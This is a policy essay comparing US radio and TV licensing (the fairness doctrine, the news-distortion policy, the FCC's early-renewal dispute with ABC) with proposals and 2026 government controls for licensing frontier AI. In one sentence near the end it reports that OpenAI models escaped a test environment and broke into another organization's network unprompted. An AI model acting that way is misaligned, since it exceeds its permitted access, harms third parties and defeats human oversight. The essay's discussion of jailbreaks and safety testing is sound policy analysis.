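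The fairness doctrine ended with a case about a Syracuse television station, WTVH, which had run advertisements presenting a nuclear power plant as a sound investment. A local group, the Syracuse Peace Council, complained, and the FCC at first ruled that the station had to present the other side. The station's owner argued that the doctrine was unconstitutional, and an appeals court ordered the commission to address that argument. In August 1987 the commission agreed with the owner and abandoned the doctrine. The courts let the repeal stand on policy grounds without deciding the constitutional question.

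In a 1997 article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa compared the formats of American radio stations from 1975 to 1995. The share of AM stations with news and talk formats rose from about 7% in 1987, when the fairness doctrine was repealed, to about 28% in 1995. If the doctrine had increased the coverage of public affairs, that share should have fallen after repeal. Hazlett and Sosa concluded that the doctrine had been suppressing such programs.

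The shift of music listeners from AM to FM could also explain at least part of the increase. Music sounds better on FM, so AM stations were losing those listeners and needed something else to broadcast. Talk loses little on an AM receiver, and satellite distribution was making national call-in shows cheap. Information formats grew much less on FM, which fits this explanation. But FM had overtaken AM in total listening by about 1979, so if the shift to FM were the only cause, the talk boom should have come well before 1987. The shift and the end of the duty probably both contributed, and a comparison of formats before and after one national change can't show how much each mattered. The comparison is still strong evidence against the fear that stations would stop discussing public issues without the duty. It doesn't show whether listeners heard a wider range of views, because a station with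 ten hours a day of one-sided talk also counts as an information station.

### The news-distortion policy

The FCC also kept a content policy that forbids broadcasters to distort the news deliberately. The policy developed in the late 1960s, partly in response to complaints about television coverage of the 1968 Democratic convention. At the time, the commission declined to judge whether the networks' coverage was true and asked instead for outside evidence of deliberate falsification, such as a bribe or an instruction from management. This is hard to reconcile with Matzko's claim that the FCC created the policy to chill coverage of antiwar protesters.

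The policy rarely affects anyone with that requirement in place, but without it, any report that an official considers false could become a licensing matter. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman under President Donald Trump, has repeatedly invoked the policy against reports he calls hoaxes, and in 2026 he threatened stations' licenses over their coverage of the war with Iran, according to the Cato Institute article.

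### ABC v. FCC

Carr's dispute with ABC began in September 2025, when he threatened the network over comments by its late-night comedy host, Jimmy Kimmel, about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said the matter could go the easy way or "the hard way". In its later complaint, ABC (2026) quotes him as adding that companies could act on Kimmel or "there is going to be additional work for the FCC ahead". ABC temporarily suspended Kimmel's show. It had no order to appeal because the FCC had not issued one.

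On April 28, 2026, shortly after another Kimmel joke had angered Trump, the FCC ordered all eight stations owned by ABC, a Disney subsidiary, to apply for renewal within 30 days (*In the Matter of The Walt Disney Company*, 2026). *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that their reviews had not been due until October 2028. The three-paragraph order, signed by the head of one of the agency's divisions, cites a rule that allows early renewal when that is "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation", here an inquiry into unlawful discrimination. It adds that early renewal would let the FCC check whether the stations were meeting their public-interest obligations "more broadly".

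The employment inquiry concerned Disney's diversity programs, which Carr suspected of discriminating by race. But a renewal proceeding is open to objections of every kind, so opponents could also use it to challenge ABC's programming. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that conservative groups soon petitioned the FCC to deny the licenses because of the network's alleged bias.

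The stations filed on May 28 under protest. They objected that the commission had not demanded early renewal "in over five decades" and had never demanded it from all of a network's stations at once (quoted in TV Tech, *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'*). In *Opposition of Former Chairs, Commissioners, Chiefs of Staff, General Counsels*, Goodman, Lopez and colleagues (2026) also called the proceeding unprecedented on behalf of former agency leaders.

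ABC and Disney sued on August 18 and asked for an immediate halt. The government answered that the stations were trying to escape ordinary scrutiny. The U.S. attorney Jeanine Pirro gave "the need for more information" for the discrimination inquiry as the reason for early renewal (Jacobson, *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit*, 2026). That reason is less persuasive because Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington found that Disney had responded to every query in the inquiry (NPR, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*, 2026).

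On November 25, AliKhan granted a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the suit, and wrote that it was "not a close case". To grant it, she had to find that ABC would probably win. The FCC had argued that she could not intervene before it had denied any license. She replied that a review begun in retaliation is itself unlawful and hard to undo. As quoted in Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026), she found the proceedings sufficient to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" because ABC could lose its licenses.

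ABC's lawyers gave examples of programs that had already changed. An interview with a Democratic Senate candidate went to YouTube instead of Kimmel's television show, and the talk show *The View* stopped hosting candidates before the fall elections. These examples come from ABC itself, but they are consistent with the expected effects of a threat of nonrenewal, and the changes came before any decision on the licenses.

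ABC also asked AliKhan to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" by which the FCC might coerce its editorial choices. She refused because ABC had not specified what threats it expected beyond the early renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026). The order therefore stops the early renewal proceeding but leaves Carr free, for now, to make another remark like the one about the hard way. Butts reported on November 30 that Carr said the FCC would appeal.

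The judge reportedly based her ruling on retaliation. None of the accounts by the Associated Press, NPR and Reason describes a holding on *Red Lion*, which a district judge could not have overruled anyway. ABC did not need her to overrule it, because an official can have lawful power over a license and still violate the First Amendment by using that power to punish speech.

Carr argues more broadly that free use of the public's airwaves carries duties. This correctly describes current law, and it could support rules that the FCC announces in advance and applies to every station. But it is a poor defense of an early review aimed at one network whose comedian had offended the president.

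The evidence of motive was unusually strong. NPR reports that AliKhan counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licenses, and she wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". If an official disliked a program just as much but said nothing about it in public, a court would have little more to examine than a discrimination inquiry and a rule that permits early renewal.

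### The standard or the officials

Matzko blames such abuses on the vagueness of the standard, which he calls an "open invitation" to them. He lists episodes under Roosevelt, Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon as well as Trump. In *The FCC's Public Interest Standard* (2025), a Technology Policy Institute podcast debate, Hazlett agrees that the public-interest test is "not a standard". He cites Clarence Dill, the senator who wrote much of the 1927 Act and later described the test as about the loosest the courts would accept.

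His opponent in the debate, Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, says that officials have "hijacked" a sound idea. He argues that Congress feared censorship by station owners as well as by the state, and that it chose a flexible standard but surrounded it with safeguards, above all a commission independent of the president. In his view, those safeguards have now failed. He already expected the Supreme Court to rule in *Slaughter* that presidents can remove commissioners at will. He also points out that the Federal Trade Commission extracted political promises from two merging advertising firms without a public-interest standard to rely on.

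The older cases are a problem for Feld because the commission was formally independent when the FRC silenced Shuler, when operatives turned the Fairness Doctrine against right-wing stations, and when the FCC twice renewed WLBT. Independence from the president did not protect unpopular speakers or Black viewers. But his merger example is good evidence that deleting three words from the statute would not end the pressure, and Hazlett concedes that the standard is not the only way to apply that pressure.

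Brotman, a professor of media law, puts most of the responsibility on Congress, which has never defined the public-interest standard. He wants Congress to define it or, failing that, the FCC to publish principles. A definition would have helped Shuler, who could not have known in advance how much civic discord was too much. It would have helped ABC less, because the stated grounds for what AliKhan found to be retaliation were already fairly specific rules: the ban on employment discrimination and the rule on early renewal.

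Matzko proposes selling the broadcast spectrum to the stations so that licenses no longer come up for renewal. Until then, he wants the FCC to repeal the news-distortion policy and Congress to give commissioners ten-year terms. A sale would remove the threat that Carr used against ABC, but the government would keep its power over mergers. If the spectrum had already been sold, the viewers in Jackson would have had no renewal to challenge.

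## Radio licensing as a model and as a warning for AI

A broadcast license covers one station on one frequency, but an AI license could cover a company, a training run or the release of a finished model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggests that a developer might need a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to train it. In either case, the government could license the activity or the company.

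A license to deploy works like drug approval, in that the developer shows the finished product meets safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues consider requiring a license at the training stage, because someone may steal or leak a model before its release, and a developer may use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI and thought it might be excessive for 2023 models. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, starts licensing even earlier, with the hardware. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it.

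Whether the government licenses each release or the whole company affects how much an official can hold against an applicant. When a company license comes up for renewal, the official can consider everything the company has done since the last one, rather than a single model. This broad scope is what made broadcast renewals so useful for pressuring stations.

### The bills in Congress

No federal statute yet requires a license for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, is a full licensing bill because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.

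The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow, which would amount to control over training. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

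According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July version of the act required a license for the outside organizations that check developers, rather than for developers themselves. The act's test for acceptable risk was closer to radio law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) required enough mitigation to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweighed its catastrophic risk. An official who applies that test has to estimate how much good a model will do, which is close to what the FRC asked about stations.

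### Wheeler's argument

In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, uses the radio record to argue against Altman's proposal. He writes that a license is first of all an act of exclusion. The FCC administers more than three million licenses, and in his experience they ended up protecting their holders. Broadcast licenses were supposed to bring diverse voices, competition and fairness, but the industry got those expectations weakened or removed. The lack of competition also held back innovation, and licensees turned their economic power into political power. Wheeler expects a license to be the same kind of "golden ticket" for the biggest AI companies.

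He also doubts that the government could enforce AI licensing. The FCC uses direction-finding vehicles to look for unlicensed stations, and during his time there it closed a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He argues that open-weight models would make "pirate AI" just as easy, because they are free, anyone can modify them, and they are good enough for many purposes. He quotes a leaked Google email that put the barrier to training and experimentation at "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

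Wheeler still calls Altman's proposal two-thirds right. He would keep the standards and the dedicated agency but drop the license. Government, industry and civil society would develop the standards together, and the agency would approve and enforce them. The standards would apply to everyone who offers AI, because people can commit fraud with a small model too. He cites FCC device certification as an example. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo emitted a weak radio signal, so it had to meet FCC criteria, which covered its effects on other users of the spectrum and left its design to the manufacturer.

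Wheeler's point about enrichment depends on scarcity more than he acknowledges. If the number of safety licenses were not capped, rivals that passed the tests would not be excluded, though the cost could still favor large companies. Testing that cost $20 million per model would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model but double the cost of a $20 million one. A threshold would exempt the cheaper model. The July FRONTIER Act covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A threshold would protect small developers, although Wheeler considers it a defect because it leaves small models unregulated.

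AI companies' lobbying is mixed evidence for the theory that incumbents want licenses. Altman's 2023 request for licensing fits the theory. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill that is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. A company that expected to benefit greatly from a license would presumably ask for one, although a weak federal law can also serve an incumbent by preventing a stronger one.

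The comparison with pirate radio is partly out of date. As of December 2026, the strongest models are closed, and the best open-weight models trail them by months. Open-weight models have kept improving, as Wheeler predicted, but a laptop has not been enough to reach the frontier. There were signs of this in 2023. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT from a Meta model, but Anderljung and colleagues note that the method does not seem to match the larger model's abilities.

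A license on frontier releases could delay public access to a dangerous capability by roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. If a closed model can find flaws in banking software and open-weight models will match it six months later, the banks have up to six months to fix the flaws. The delay helps substantially against hacking, but much less against a danger that nobody can patch, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

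In another respect, the pirate-radio comparison makes enforcement look too easy. The FCC can locate a pirate station whenever it transmits and shut it down, but a downloaded model emits no signal to trace, and no regulator can recall every copy. An American license could stop an American developer only before it published a model's weights, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Device certification is also closer to licensing than Wheeler suggests, since a manufacturer needs the FCC's clearance before selling such a toy. Certification does little harm because the FCC can clear any number of toys and never asks whether a different toy would serve the public better. An AI license could work the same way if regulators had something as definite to measure as a toy's emissions, which a technician can compare with a numerical limit. In 2024, however, Smith described the science of AI evaluation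 as "very much in its infancy".

### The case for a commission

Topper would copy the radio model more completely, with a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission patterned on the FRC and FCC. He claims that public knowledge is a public asset, but the rest of his argument is historical. Congress regulated radio early but barely regulated the internet, and he blames that neglect for the spread of misinformation. He says lawsuits are a poor substitute because they are slow and expensive and favor companies with unlimited money. This is a fair argument for some standing regulator. But Topper leaves out the times when radio regulators punished critics of public officials, and his commission would have a similar opportunity because it would judge whether AI systems' conclusions are true.

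Senator Michael Bennet proposed another expert body, a Digital Platform Commission, in 2022, though for online platforms in general.

Reed Hundt, FCC chair from 1993 to 1997, makes a stronger case without asking for licenses. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act*, Hundt (2026) complains that about a dozen agencies have named roles in AI policy (he credits Anthropic's Claude with the count) and that more than a dozen congressional committees oversee it. He wants at least one body of officials who understand what the developers are doing. He thinks the developers need it too, because they are investing tens of billions of dollars and cannot plan around ad hoc government decisions.

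He also proposes a national auction to match data center developers with communities willing to host them in return for benefits such as cheap, clean power. This borrows from the FCC's auctions rather than its licenses. An auction suits land and electricity, which are scarce in the ordinary sense.

The White House had taken the opposite view earlier in 2026. In its policy framework, it told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

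### Trump v. Slaughter

Two days before Hundt spoke, the Supreme Court made an independent AI commission much harder to create. President Trump had fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, none of which he alleged. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts held that this restriction violates the separation of powers.

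Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who answers for how subordinates use it and so must be able to dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, which the Court counts as executive work. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld limits on removing FTC commissioners. Three justices dissented. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their removal protection because of the Fed's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

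The decision concerns the FTC's statute, but it is fairly safe to infer that it would apply to an AI commission. The Court says an agency exercises executive power when it applies a law against private parties, and refusing a developer a license would be a clear example. A new commission also could not rely on the Federal Reserve's history.

Hundt thinks the main loss is bipartisanship rather than independence. Almost all the FCC's decisions in his time were unanimous, partly because a dissent made it easier for a court to reverse the agency, which gave the majority a reason to compromise. A president who can fire the opposing party's commissioners can get unanimity without compromising. The radio record suggests that formal independence was a weaker safeguard than its defenders remember, but a dissenting commissioner could at least tell the public and the courts what was wrong with a decision.

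The Congressional Research Service lists rules that Congress could still adopt, including quorum and supermajority requirements. For example, if the law requires four votes for any action by a five-seat commission and the president's party holds three seats, the majority needs one vote from the other party. If the president fires both members from the other party, the remaining three can't act.

A commission that cannot vote cannot impose a new penalty on a company, but it also cannot grant a license. If a developer needs approval to release a model, the commission's failure to vote has the same effect as a refusal. Congress could make approval automatic unless the commission rejects an application by a deadline, but then a deadlock would let a dangerous model through.

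### Control without a license

The federal government began to influence AI releases in 2026 without any of these bills. Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. They could also volunteer to choose those partners with the government. The order expressly did not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

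Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department did not at first disclose its security concern. According to a letter from five senators, published in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), later accounts described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. After private negotiations, the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

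Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch but said the government had asked it to limit the release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

The security reasons were serious. In April, Anthropic had announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and in July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organization's network without being instructed to. Early access gives the operators of hospitals, banks and utilities time to repair their systems. Keeping the benchmark secret is also defensible, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass.

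*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that the government is now in effect licensing models, because it sets the standard, chooses the early users and decides the release date. The paper says OpenAI cooperated because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing fits, although a company that wants good relations with the government might have agreed anyway. The paper also describes a hypothetical case in which the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the framework is unpublished.

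The government's role has grown since August. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December it had given frontier AI developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, which seems more like a requirement than an invitation. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as effectively formalizing the administration's current approach.

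| | Radio licensing from 1927 | Control of AI releases in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | An act of Congress written for radio | General export-control powers, plus an order that disclaims licensing |
| Criteria | A public but undefined standard | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
| Hearing | Stations could argue their case at a hearing | Anthropic negotiated in private |
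| Appeal | A route to a federal court | No right of appeal in the June order |

The radio procedure was not generous, but the stations that received General Order 32 had more than six weeks to prepare for a hearing, while Anthropic had hours. General Electric also went to court and won. An emergency can justify acting first and explaining later, and the Center for American Progress proposes giving the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. A developer could already sue on constitutional grounds, as ABC did, but it would have to build its case without published criteria.

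The closest radio precedent for the AI framework of summer 2026 is probably Hoover's licensing system before the 1927 Act. That system collapsed within months of Zenith's refusal to cooperate. The AI framework also depends on cooperation, so a developer that openly refused to take part could show how little power the government has to enforce it. The government would still have export controls, which are a stronger threat than anything Hoover had.

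### One application under two laws

Suppose a developer's chatbot writes a poem mocking the president, who then calls for the company to lose its license. A few weeks after the poem, the developer's new model passes a stated cybersecurity test.

Under a public-interest standard, the test result is only one consideration. The president's supporters file objections about the chatbot's political bias. The agency asks for more documents and schedules a hearing on whether the release would serve the public, without mentioning the poem. If the model would earn $5 million a day, a 90-day inquiry costs the developer $450 million even if the agency eventually approves the model. Making the chatbot more polite about the president would be much cheaper. If the agency refuses approval, the developer has to persuade a court that the real reason was retaliation, and few officials leave as much evidence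 as ABC had.

Now suppose the statute has a closed list of tests, covering hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. The agency must publish the pass marks in advance and, within 30 days, approve any model that meets them. A developer whose model passes gets its license even if the president is angry, because the agency can refuse only by naming a test the model failed, and a court can compare the score with the pass mark.

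But someone has to write and revise the tests. The agency could add a test for "manipulation" and use it to grade a chatbot's political answers, or raise a pass mark after seeing a model's score. It could also fail any model in which testers find a jailbreak. Persistent testers can probably find one in almost any model, so every developer would fail and the agency could choose which failures to overlook. The June controls on Anthropic show that even a narrow jailbreak can have serious consequences. If the tests are classified, a developer may not be able to tell whether a competitor faced the same ones.

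Congress could require the agency to adopt each test by a public rule, apply it to every developer and exempt pending applications. A judge with a security clearance could review any test that had to stay secret. Using outside testers would make it somewhat harder for the president to influence the results, though an agency that licenses the testers can pressure them too.

These protections take time, and Smith suggests that speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator. If researchers discover a new kind of attack while an application is pending, the agency might have to approve a model it knows is dangerous. The statute would need an emergency power to hold a model back. An angry president could misuse that power too, unless each order expired within weeks and a court could see the evidence for it.
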